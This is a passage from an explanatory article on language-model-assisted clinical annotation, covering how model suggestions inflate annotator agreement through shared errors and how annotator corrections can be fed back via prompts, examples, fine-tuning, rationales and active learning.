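The participants also became more alike in accuracy. The reported intervals imply that the standard deviation of their accuracy on current grades fell from about 10 percentage points to about 4. Some of this change is desirable, since it probably means that the weakest annotators improved. But about 19% of the current grades were still wrong, and random errors at that rate would make an alpha above 0.8 hard to reach, so participants must often have departed from the reference in the same way. The reference itself may have been debatable in some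 of those cases.

### What could have caused the convergence

Gallifant and colleagues think the annotators probably converged because they anchored on the model's suggestions, which left less room for individual readings of ambiguous notes. They see the increased agreement as a potential benefit for registries and drug safety, perhaps as valuable as the time saved. But they warn that the same anchoring could lead reviewers to accept the model's output without enough scrutiny, and they acknowledge that the trial could not distinguish this from a gain in consistency. To tell the two apart, they would have needed to compare the annotators' accuracy on labels the model got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong.

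Agreement may also have risen because the unassisted arm worked in a spreadsheet. The assisted arm used an application with suggestions, highlighted evidence, keyboard shortcuts and structured fields, all of which the spreadsheet lacked, so the effect of the suggestions can't be separated from that of the interface. Participants gave the spreadsheet a usability score of 45.7 out of 100 and the application 67.4. Entering 36 labels per note in a spreadsheet is slow, and putting a label in the wrong row or column would lower both accuracy and agreement. A fairer comparison would have used the same application with the suggestions turned off. The interface probably explains part of the time saved, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise in alpha from 0.22 to 0.85.

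The size of that rise also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Alpha and kappa are very sensitive to how common each label is, so a gain of 0.63 in alpha cannot be compared directly with a gain of five points in accuracy. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example in which two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. Nearly all the verdicts were "yes", so the examiners would have agreed 86% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common. The examiners still disagreed on seven dogs, but kappa rose to 0.77.

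The grades in the trial were probably also unevenly distributed, with "absent" the most common, so removing a modest number of disagreements could have raised alpha considerably.

### A worked example

Agreement can rise more than accuracy even when the labels are evenly balanced and the interface stays the same. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and are not fitted to the trial.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each note describes a current reaction, and half of the notes do. Each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

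agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Both say "yes" half of the time, so they would agree on 50% of the notes by chance:

kappa = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

Now both annotators see suggestions from a model that is right 85% of the time. On each note, each of them adopts the model's label with a probability of 80% and otherwise judges as before. They do this independently, whether or not the model is right, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to their own. Each annotator's accuracy becomes:

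accuracy = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68 + 0.16 = 0.84

Whether two annotators agree depends on how many of them adopted the model's suggestion. If only one did, they agree when the suggestion matches the other annotator's label, whether that label is right or wrong.

| Who adopts the model's label | Share of notes | Chance that they agree | Contribution to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.6400 |
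| Only one | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71 | 0.2272 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.0272 |

The contributions add up to 0.8944. Chance agreement is still 50%, so:

kappa = (0.8944 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.79

Accuracy has risen by four points, while kappa has more than doubled, mostly because the annotators copied the same source. Two annotators who were each 84% accurate and made unrelated mistakes would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), giving a kappa of 0.46. Better accuracy therefore accounts for 0.10 of the increase in kappa, and copying accounts for the other 0.33. Someone who saw a kappa of 0.79 and assumed that the annotators had worked independently would conclude that each was about 94% accurate.

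### Where the shared errors go

The example also shows what happens to the mistakes. When the model is right, an annotator errs only by ignoring it and then misjudging the note, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. When the model is wrong, the annotator errs by adopting its label or by misjudging the note alone, which has a probability of 0.8 + 0.04, or 0.84. The probability that both annotators are wrong about the same note is therefore:

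both wrong = 0.85 × 0.04² + 0.15 × 0.84² = 0.107

Without the model, this figure was 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Each annotator now makes fewer mistakes, but they make the same mistake on nearly three times as many notes.

This matters because many projects use disagreement to find errors. Suppose a senior clinician reviews every note on which the annotators disagree and always settles it correctly. Without the model's suggestions, the clinician reviews 32% of the notes, and the finished dataset is 96% accurate. With the suggestions, each annotator's labels are more accurate, but the clinician reviews only 11% of the notes, and the finished dataset is 89% accurate.

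Adding more annotators does not solve the problem. A majority vote among five independent annotators, each 80% accurate, is right 94% of the time. If all five use the model in the way described, the majority is right only 85% of the time, because the group nearly always repeats the model's mistakes.

Kappa is also weak evidence of how good the suggestions were. In the next table, the two annotators are the same, but the model or how they use it changes.

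| Model's accuracy | How often annotators adopt its label | Annotators' accuracy | Kappa | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | n/a | 80% | 0.36 | 4% |
| 85% | 80% of the time | 84% | 0.79 | 11% |
| 70% | 80% of the time | 72% | 0.73 | 21% |
| 50% | 80% of the time | 56% | 0.65 | 35% |
| 85% | 80% when it is right, 20% when it is wrong | 91% | 0.73 | 2% |

Suggestions from a model that guesses at random still raise kappa from 0.36 to 0.65, while making the labels much less accurate. In the last row, the annotators reject most of the model's mistakes and reach 91% accuracy, with a kappa of 0.73. Annotators who follow a poor model have the same kappa but are right only 72% of the time, and those who follow the better model indiscriminately have a higher kappa, 0.79. A team that chose its workflow by kappa would therefore prefer the indiscriminate annotators to those who reject most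 of the model's mistakes.

The example's least realistic assumption is that unassisted annotators make unrelated mistakes. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, criticise earlier simulations for treating raters as independent. People who rate the same patients tend to make correlated decisions, because they share training or because some patients are harder to judge. With correlated mistakes, kappa would start above 0.36 and have less room to rise. If the notes that are hard for annotators also mislead the model, its suggestions would improve accuracy by less than the example implies.

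### When annotators agree with the model more than with each other

In the worked example, each annotator agrees with the model on 94% of the notes (kappa 0.88). The two annotators agree with each other less (kappa 0.79) because they disagree with the model on different notes.

Gallifant and colleagues found the same pattern in a field study they ran before the trial. Over three months, two research coordinators used the application to annotate 299 notes for another project. On grade, their kappa with each other was 0.80, while their average kappa with the model was 0.89. Agreement between the coordinators fell to 0.55 for notes 101 to 150, then recovered to between 0.71 and 0.93. They spent 161 seconds per note, compared with an estimated 600 seconds without assistance.

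If two people start from the same suggestions and change them independently, their kappa with each other should be roughly the product of their kappas with the model. The product here is 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79, almost exactly the kappa the field study found. The rule is exact only for balanced yes-or-no labels, so this is a rough check for grades. If the coordinators had often corrected the same mistakes, they should have agreed with each other more than this. So either the model made few mistakes that they could recognise, or they mostly did not catch the same ones.

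The field study cannot show whether agreement reflected accuracy or shared reliance on the model's suggestions. The coordinators' kappa of 0.89 with the model indicates accuracy only if the model was right, and the results include no comparison with reference labels. The study also had no period without suggestions, so it is unclear how well the coordinators would have agreed on their own.

### Evidence from other medical tasks

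*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* measured agreement and accuracy with the same version of kappa, so the two can be compared directly. When pathologists had an AI tool, their average kappa with each other rose from 0.616 to 0.736, and their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.675 to 0.73. Agreement improved about twice as much as accuracy. The pathologists had agreed more with the reference than with one another, but with the tool they agreed about equally with both.

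Accuracy can also improve substantially. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, had reviewers judge whether 160 patients had developed skin reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors. One pair read the notes unaided, and the other saw a language model's verdict with supporting excerpts. F1 was 0.88 for the assisted pair and 0.77 for the unaided pair, while kappa was 0.82 for the assisted pair and 0.50 for the unaided pair. The assisted reviewers also outperformed the model, so they were not simply copying it.

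However, the assisted and unaided pairs were different people, and with only two reviewers in each, the assisted pair may just have been better. The results also suggest that the assisted reviewers shared errors. If about a third of the patients had a reaction, as the reported precision suggests, two reviewers with the reported error rates and unrelated mistakes would have agreed on about 74% of patients without the model and 85% with it. The unaided pair agreed on 76.5%, close to the prediction. The assisted pair agreed on 92.6%, so they disagreed only about half as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

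In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed more and were more accurate with AI assistance, but they also adopted most of the AI's mistakes. Agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%. Their ability to tell normal from abnormal findings, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, where 50% is chance. When the AI missed a finding, readers followed it in 70% of cases, and when it raised a false alarm, they followed it in 76%.

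Showing annotators a model's suggestions does not always make them agree more. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, kappa between radiologists was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. Each radiologist gave almost the same scores in both conditions (kappa above 0.95), so the software had little influence on them. Agreement in the *Digital Registrar* project was also nearly the same when the pathologists re-annotated some of the reports without the model's drafts.

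### When consistency is valuable in itself

A registry exists largely to compare hospitals, treatments and years. *The National Cancer Database Conforms to the Standardized Framework* describes how American cancer registries try to make their data comparable with common manuals and codes, so that everyone abstracts the same item by the same rule. If two hospitals have the same rate of lung inflammation but one has a strict annotator and the other a lenient one, the registry will show a difference that does not exist. If both annotators tended to miss mild cases, both recorded rates would be too low, but the comparison could still be sound.

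Inconsistent methods may be distorting research on immune-related reactions. *Variation in the Assessment of Immune-Related Adverse Event Occurrence, Grade, and Timing* (Hsiehchen, Watters and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies of Japanese lung cancer patients taking the same drug, in which the reported rate of lung inflammation ranged from 2% to 18%. None of these studies described in detail how the reactions were identified. Applying a single model to all the records would at least have ruled out differences between annotators as an explanation for this range.

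The system that Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025) tested in *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* is intended to find patients to register in a biobank within 96 hours of a reaction. Consistency matters here too, because applying the same threshold to every patient makes the resulting collection easier to interpret, even if some clinicians would choose a different threshold.

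A shared error cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same size on both sides. A model may miss more reactions at a hospital with unfamiliar note templates, and annotators who follow it will reproduce that difference in the registry. Replacing the model with a new version could also make the recorded rate of a reaction rise or fall suddenly when the true rate hasn't changed. Even a consistent error is a problem when the absolute rate matters, such as when a doctor tells a patient how likely a drug is to cause harm.

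### When agreement hides real ambiguity

Some of the disagreement that suggestions remove does not come from mistakes. Hsiehchen and colleagues had two experienced oncologists review the full records of 52 patients using the same written procedure. For seven of eight reactions, their agreement (kappa) on whether the reaction had occurred was between 0.37 and 0.64. At least one of them found lung inflammation in 40% of patients, but both found it in only 21%.

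The oncologists disagreed more when patients had been treated for longer or had more other illnesses, which gave the oncologists more possible causes to choose from. They agreed best on an underactive thyroid (kappa 0.8), which has clear laboratory signs and rarely has another cause during treatment. Carelessness does not explain the disagreement well, because they recorded the same start date for the drug in 98% of cases and did not disagree more about patients with longer records.

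Expert reviewers in *Phenotyping Hepatic Immune-Related Adverse Events* had similar difficulty. They agreed on whether the patient had a reaction in 44 of 63 cases, and on the grade in only 9 of 19. The sample deliberately included patients whose status was unclear, so agreement on ordinary patients would probably be higher.

If a model had suggested a grade for each of these patients, the reviewers might well have agreed on most of the grades. The records would have been just as ambiguous, but a researcher using the labels could no longer tell which were uncertain. A high alpha also would not show that the grading scale was clear enough to apply without the model.

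Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using a task where reasonable people differ. Crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Without AI assistance, 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by all five of an excerpt's annotators. When the software highlighted those labels in advance, this rose to 38%.

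The suggestions also changed what annotators found in the conversations. A majority of unassisted annotators labeled only 4 of 200 excerpts as showing people basing their vaccine decisions on data. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, a majority applied that label to 19. Schroeder and colleagues note that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their agreement. They argue that researchers can treat the higher agreement as a sign of reliability only if they are confident that the model interprets each label more correctly than people do. Crowdworkers may be easier to influence than clinicians, but the argument applies to both.

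Agreement between annotators is stronger evidence of accuracy when they contradict the model's suggestion, because they could not have got their shared answer from the model. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, there were 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76 of them.

Disagreement can also show where a project's guidelines are incomplete. Suppose the guidelines for the chest-pain note ask for the onset but do not define it. Among ten unassisted annotators, some would mark "around 6 this morning" and others "about an hour before arrival", revealing the need for a rule. If all ten accepted the model's suggestion, the project would adopt the model's definition without anyone choosing it. Gallifant and colleagues used disagreement this way when preparing their reference labels,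 revising the guidelines after each pilot round until agreement exceeded 0.70 for every reaction. Like model suggestions, these revisions made annotators more consistent, but they did so through written rules that a clinician could read and dispute.

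## How annotators' corrections can improve the model

Gallifant and colleagues used disagreements between annotators to improve their written guidelines. A project can also use annotators' corrections to improve the model. To do so, it must decide what to store from each correction and how to feed it back to the model. These choices determine how many corrections the project needs and what can go wrong.

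### What each action reveals

The table shows what the model could learn from each of an annotator's four possible actions on the chest-pain note.

| Action | Example | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Leaves "Pressure" marked as quality | The suggestion may be right | Whether the annotator checked it |
| Edit | Moves the onset to "around 6 this morning" | The first answer was wrong and the second is right | Which rule separates the two |
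| Deletion | Removes the 7/10 | This span should not have this label | Why it is wrong, and whether another span is right |
| Addition | Marks "Worse on the stairs" as provocation | The model missed something | Why the model missed it |

An edit is usually the most informative action because it gives both a wrong answer and a right one for the same text. A deletion only rules an answer out. The annotator would delete the 7/10 in the same way if it were a date that the model had misread as a score. Additions are the main evidence of what the model overlooks, but Levy and colleagues' participants added fewer missing spans once the software had marked others. A project that trains its model only on corrected pre-annotations will therefore get too few additions.

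Acceptances are the most common action and the weakest evidence. Suppose 85% of a model's labels are right, and an annotator keeps all of those and 17% of the wrong ones, the median rate in Levy and colleagues' experiment. The share of accepted labels that are right is then

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.17) = 0.97

The figure would be 0.91 for the participant who kept 58% of the wrong labels, and 0.85, the same as before review, for someone who accepted everything without looking. The software records acceptances identically in all three cases.

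Even a correct edit can be bad training data. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by a language model. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, the clinician might have known a recent test result or remembered a conversation. Such an edit may improve the note, but a model trained to imitate it has to guess the missing information. Other edits reflect one clinician's preferences, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs.

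Span annotation offers some protection against labels based on information that isn't in the note, because the annotator has to mark the relevant words. If a clinician remembers that a patient rated the chest pain 8/10 but the note doesn't mention it, there is nothing to mark. Annotators can still rely on such memories when they label a whole document, for example when they grade the severity of a drug reaction.

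### Five routes back to the model

The correction to the onset could influence later suggestions in five ways.

| Route | What the project stores | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer definition | "Onset is when the chief complaint first began, even if it stopped and returned." | The instructions the model reads before every note |
| Worked example | The chest-pain note with its corrected labels | The examples the model reads before a new note |
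| Fine-tuning | The same note and labels, together with many others | The model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output |
| Marked evidence | The label and the words that justify it: "Started around 6 this morning, went away, then came back" | The model's weights |
| Active learning | A ranking of unlabelled notes by how useful their labels should be | The notes that annotators see next, and the model once it learns from their labels |

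### Rewriting the definition

A system can learn a new definition from one correction if someone can state the rule behind it. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that labels text with readable rules, one of which had marked case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. After a person wrote a sentence forbidding this, F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Similar feedback on two other labels raised their F1 by 3.4 and 0.6 points. The whole repair took 92 seconds, but F1 for a label that had received no feedback fell from 40.4 to 37.7.

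The onset definition could also have side effects. Suppose a patient has had chest pain on and off for ten years and comes in because of an attack that began at noon. A model that follows the definition literally may mark "ten years". The project would then need an exception, which could conflict with another rule.

A team can look for patterns across several errors before changing the prompt. For *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025), reviewers compared a model's predictions with the reference labels and added a general description of the errors to the prompt. They needed only a handful of training examples to identify the common errors. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), which concerns disease names in research abstracts, a language model wrote a report on the causes of the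 errors and possible fixes, and a human expert used it to revise the guidelines.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar loop that stops when agreement with the reference labels reaches a set level, or when a revision does not improve on the previous version. The second condition guards against revisions that fix one problem and create another, as long as the score covers all the labels.

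#### A tool that turns feedback into rules

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application that shows annotators these revisions. The user writes feedback in plain language, and the software turns it into a proposed rule and shows how the prompt would change. If the user approves, the software saves a new version of the prompt.

The software can also derive rules from existing labels. It uses one part of the labelled data to find errors, another to choose between prompts and undo harmful changes, and a third to test the final prompt once.

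Yuan and colleagues tested this second method on messages between people and AI companion chatbots. Two trained coders had labelled the messages on four questions about what users disclosed. The revised prompts raised the model's average agreement with the first coder from 58.5% to 71.5%, and with the second from 56.1% to 63.5%, though agreement with the first coder fell slightly on one question. The coders had labelled between 124 and 330 messages for each question, which is far more than one correction but realistic for a small project.

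Prompts tuned to one coder reflected that coder's own reading of the guidelines. The coders agreed on how intimate a disclosure was for only 34.8% of messages. A prompt tuned to the first coder matched that coder's labels on 75.2% of the test messages and the second coder's on 41.0%. A prompt tuned to the second coder matched that coder's labels on 71.4% and the first coder's on 51.4%. The test had only 35 messages, but the differences are large.

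If the chest-pain annotators disagreed about what "onset" means, a prompt tuned to one annotator's corrections would appear to improve when the project scored it against that annotator's labels. The project should settle the definition before tuning the prompt. Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not show how effective written feedback is, because they used only existing labels and no annotators used the live system.

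#### Measured gains in clinical work

Several recent clinical projects measured performance before and after revising their prompts. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), a model wrote discharge summaries for newborns in intensive care. Prompt revisions reduced omissions from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient (p = 0.028). Unsupported statements fell from 0.095 to 0.072 per patient, but this drop and the small improvements in overall quality were not statistically significant.

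*MedError* (2025), a framework for analysing errors in clinical concept extraction, also produced modest gains. Changes meant to reduce missed concepts slightly raised recall, and later changes meant to reduce false positives raised precision.

The benefit of feedback depends partly on the model. In *Evaluation of large language models for antimicrobial classification* (2025), all four models became significantly more accurate after feedback. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored above 99%, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Copilot still misclassified about a fifth of the items.

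Repeated revision can also make a prompt look better than it is. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (2026) revised its prompts over 20 cycles, using notes from the same 100 patients, until accuracy passed 90%. If each patient's result is either right or wrong, a prompt that is truly 88% accurate has about a one-in-five chance of scoring above 90% on 100 patients. Over many revisions, one version could easily pass by luck, although 20 cycles offer fewer chances than 20 independent tests would, because the versions would share many of their errors.

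*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a tutorial on behavioural health notes, advises researchers to refine prompts on development data, never on the final test set.

### Adding the note as a worked example

A worked example is useful when annotators can recognise the right answer but struggle to state the rule. The chest-pain note shows what to do when pain stops and returns, without anyone having to define an episode. A single example can change the model's output, but only a limited number fit in the prompt. If a project has hundreds, its software has to choose which to include with each new note, usually the ones most similar to it. A correction then helps only if the software retrieves it for the notes it applies to.

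The example includes every label on the note, even if the annotator corrected only one. If the annotator fixes the onset but overlooks the 7/10, the example still shows the model the wrong severity, so someone should review the whole note before it enters the prompt. Each use of the example also exposes a patient's text, so a hospital may have to remove identifying details or restrict where the model runs.

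The model may learn the wrong feature from the example, because "Around 6 this morning" is both the start of the complaint and the first time mentioned in the note. If a later note reads "Similar episode in March, resolved after treatment. Today's new pain started at noon," a model that has learned to choose the first time will mark March instead of noon. A second example in which the first time mentioned isn't the start of the complaint could help, but the project team would have to anticipate the confusion.

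One of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons suggests that adding examples to good instructions does not always help much. They tried several programs that rewrite prompts automatically, using the first coder's labels. A program that searched for both instructions and examples reached an average accuracy of 73.9%, and one that revised the prompt based on the model's errors reached 73.8%. The comparison used only one coder's labels on a non-clinical task, so clinical projects would need to run their own.

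### Fine-tuning on corrected labels

Luo and colleagues relied entirely on the prompt in their OPQRST study and list the lack of fine-tuning as a limitation. Fine-tuning on annotators' corrections changes the model itself, so a correction can affect the model's output even when the prompt contains no related rule or example.

During training, the model reads the chest-pain note and assigns a probability to the corrected answer. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of −ln(0.2), or 1.61. The training program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. If the probability later rises to 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.51. The program repeats this over many notes, because training heavily on one could make the model memorise it or perform worse on others. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small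 set of additional ones, which takes fewer computing resources.

*Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression* (2026) used about 33,900 sentence-level annotations of Dutch clinical text for its extraction models. It also tested the models on 2,638 annotations that clinicians had checked, then added these to the training data. Reusing test annotations this way provides more training examples, but the project then needs new test labels to measure the next version fairly.

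#### What happens when a model imitates every edit

Real edits to clinical notes are rarely public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays from each stay's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's summary for the same patient. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on the edited drafts, using either all the edits or only selected ones.

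Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' own. The model Qwen's score on one measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but its score for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models showed the same pattern. The models had learned to include the kinds of detail that clinicians add, even when nothing in the earlier notes supported it.

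Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to identify the unsupported edits and undo them before training. Models trained on these filtered edits kept much of the improvement, with little or no loss of factual accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions. In 80% of cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the notes than that of the model trained on all edits. In 90%, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

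The filter agreed with clinicians on whether an edit had support in only 78% of the cases checked for one model. Some edits may have looked unsupported because the dataset lacked notes that the clinicians had seen. Because the edits were simulated, the experiment cannot show how much harm real ones would do, but it does show that a summary can move closer to what a clinician would write while becoming less faithful to the record. Most of the team had ties to Abridge, which sells software that drafts clinical notes, although a finding that raw edits can harm a model is unlikely to be good publicity for the company.

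The onset correction would pass this kind of filter because "around 6 this morning" is in the note, but the filter would not test whether the project's definition of onset was right.

#### Finding additions without relying on annotators

A model's omissions are hard to collect from annotators who look mainly at its suggestions. *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (2025) used a separate search for text patterns to find them. The search and a further check identified nearly 17,000 mentions of current symptoms or other clinical details that the extraction model had missed. After fine-tuning, the model captured about 5% more mentions, and the accuracy of the whole system improved slightly. A similar search for "worse" and "better" would have found the sentence about the stairs in the chest-pain note, whether or not the annotator noticed it.

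#### Retraining while the annotator works

Earlier systems could retrain within seconds because they used much simpler models. In Trivedi, Dadashzadeh and colleagues' *Interactive NLP in Clinical Care* (2019), 15 physicians looked for incidental findings in the radiology reports of trauma patients, such as a lung nodule on a scan taken to check for injuries. The software highlighted likely findings, and the physicians could confirm them, remove them or add others. It retrained the model whenever a physician moved to another patient.

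The first model had learned from only six patients. After physicians had spent an hour reviewing an average of about 29 patients each, F1 for identifying reports with a finding had risen from 0.31 to 0.75. Recall rose from 0.19 to 0.72, while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.77. The model initially missed most findings, so physicians' additions probably accounted for most of the improvement.

The software treated any highlights that a physician left unchanged as correct, which Trivedi and colleagues call "implicit feedback". A physician may open a report without checking all of it, so some of these labels may have been unexamined output from the model. The software hid its predictions for some patients and still learned from the physicians' labels for them, which partly guarded against this problem. The improvement therefore did not come from corrected suggestions alone.

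The physicians also saved some time, taking 134 seconds per patient with highlights and 148 without. *Markup* (2021), which describes a tool that suggests annotations for clinic letters, reports a 14.2% time saving for two annotators, although the times it lists imply about 23%.

The first labels often bring the largest gains. In *SpatialFinder* (2026), which ranks regions of tissue images, most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 20 minutes of pathologists' labelling, and gains then levelled off. The pattern may differ for clinical text, because rare phrasings keep appearing long after a model has learned the common ones.

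### Training on the evidence that people mark

An annotator who corrects a label could also mark the words that justify it. In principle, this should help the model learn from fewer notes, because the marks show which of the several hundred words in a note matter. However, the largest clinical test of this idea gave a disappointing result.

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classified pathology reports from three American cancer registries into 69 primary cancer sites, the organs or tissues where the cancers began. The registries' software had coded many of the reports, and specialists reviewed about 10% of those. When specialists rejected the software's code, they entered the right one and highlighted the text that supported it, and the study used these highlighted passages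 as its rationales.

The dataset had 99,125 such rationales from 89,718 reports. A typical rationale was about 14 words long and covered 4% of its report. Metzner and colleagues added rationales to the training data as separate short documents, each with the same label as its full report. They kept some to test how well the models' attention matched the highlights. For comparison, they trained other models on an equal number of additional labelled reports instead.

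They tested two versions of a language model designed for long clinical documents. The second had an extra component that helped it focus on relevant words and phrases. The table shows accuracy and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for all cancer sites so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

| Training data | Basic model, accuracy | Basic model, macro F1 | Phrase model, accuracy | Phrase model, macro F1 |
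|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| The same reports and 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| The same reports and 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Models trained with additional reports scored higher than those trained with added rationales in every comparison. Metzner and colleagues advise projects that want better accuracy to label new documents instead of adding rationales to old ones. The results clearly support this advice for the basic model, which gained almost nothing from rationales. But rationales gave the phrase model about 70% of the macro F1 gain that new reports did, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap.

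The comparison matched the number of items, not the hours of work. A specialist who has just read a report to correct its code can highlight 14 words quickly, whereas labelling a new report means reading about 600 words. Metzner and colleagues did not measure these times, but they agree with earlier researchers that marking the label and the rationale together gives the best return. The new reports may also have had an advantage because they were a random sample, like most of the test reports. The reports with rationales were ones the registries' software had got wrong, so they were probably less typical.

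Another experiment helps explain why the rationales added so little. When Metzner and colleagues removed the words specialists had highlighted and trained the basic model on what remained, its accuracy was 88.1%, almost the same as with full reports. When they trained it on the highlights alone, accuracy fell to 80.1%. Pathology reports evidently repeat or imply the cancer site in many places, and the model could use clues outside the highlights.

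Adding small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 for each of ten common cancer sites, and overall performance usually fell slightly. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.554 with 500 rationales but fell to 0.432 with 1,000. Selecting the rationales that best supported the model's prediction did not make the results consistent. A project with a few hundred highlighted notes therefore has little reason to expect this method to help.

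In preliminary tests, they also tried teaching the basic model which words in a report belonged to the rationale. This gave a macro F1 of 0.525, lower than the 0.547 from training on reports alone. Using the highlights to direct the model's attention gave 0.573, which was better than adding them as separate documents to the basic model (0.562) but worse than adding them to the phrase model (0.592).

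The highlights' original positions were lost during processing, so the researchers marked every occurrence of the highlighted words, which may have contributed to the poor results. If an annotator highlighted "pain" in the chest-pain note, this method would also mark the word in "chronic low back pain".

These models choose one code for a whole report and do not generate text, so a current language model might make better use of the evidence. The rationales did slightly increase the overlap between the words the models attended to and the words people highlighted, but for word-level attention, training on additional reports gave a similar overlap.

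### Choosing which notes to label next

*Active learning* uses the model to decide which unlabelled notes annotators should see next. A common method selects the notes about which the model is least certain. Suppose that, for the onset time in one note, the model gives "about an hour before arrival" a probability of 0.52 and "around 6 this morning" a probability of 0.45. Its uncertainty is 1 − 0.52, or 0.48. For a note that says only "pain began yesterday", it might give "yesterday" a probability of 0.97, for an uncertainty of 0.03. Labelling more notes like the first should improve the model more than labelling more like the second.

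The model improves only after it has been trained on the new labels; the ranking does not change it. A project can start with very few labels, but the first rankings will then be unreliable.

Researchers used to test active learning mainly by simulation, revealing existing labels to the model one at a time as if an annotator had just made them. Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, tested a method in simulation and with two nurses. The task was to mark medical problems, treatments and tests. Their program grouped sentences by topic and chose ones the model was uncertain about from different groups, so that annotators would not label several nearly identical sentences in a row.

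In the simulation, the model's F1 reached 0.713 after about 7,200 words of active learning, compared with 0.696 for randomly chosen sentences. Choosing sentences by uncertainty alone gave 0.697, no real improvement on random selection.

Each nurse then spent two hours annotating random sentences and, a week later, two hours on sentences chosen by the program.

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, active learning | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, active learning |
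|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words in those sentences | 8,023 | 6,333 | 7,325 | 6,455 |
| Spans marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Model's F1 after two hours | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Active learning gave a slightly worse model for one nurse and a slightly better one for the other. The program selected long sentences with many medical terms, averaging 27 words compared with about 12 for random sentences. The simulation had accounted for length by counting words, but assumed that every word took the same time. The nurses actually annotated the selected sentences more slowly, at 53 to 54 words a minute compared with 62 to 68 for random ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the extra annotation time had strongly offset the extra information.

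For each nurse, the better model came from the session where they marked more spans, so their pace may have mattered as much as the choice of sentences. Both nurses used random selection first, so practice could have given active learning a small advantage. With only two annotators, the experiment cannot establish which method is better in general. It does show why a project should measure savings in hours rather than in the number of notes or words.

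Newer methods try to include the annotator's time in the ranking. *CAL-Log* (Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, 2026) reports that its method reached an F1 of 0.80 on general text-classification tasks 3.3 times as fast as one established method and 3.9 times as fast as uncertainty sampling. In a small live trial, its estimates of seven users' reading speeds matched what the users reported. This supports the method's time estimates, but it does not show that clinicians would save as much time.

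Uncertainty sampling also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, and better estimates of time would not fix this. If the model wrongly gives the 7/10 a probability of 0.95 as the severity of chest pain, the note is ranked as easy. The same happens if the model is confident that "Worse on the stairs" needs no label. To find such errors, annotators also need to see some notes on which the model is confident, and a random sample is the simplest way to include them.

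## How a model's errors return through training and test data

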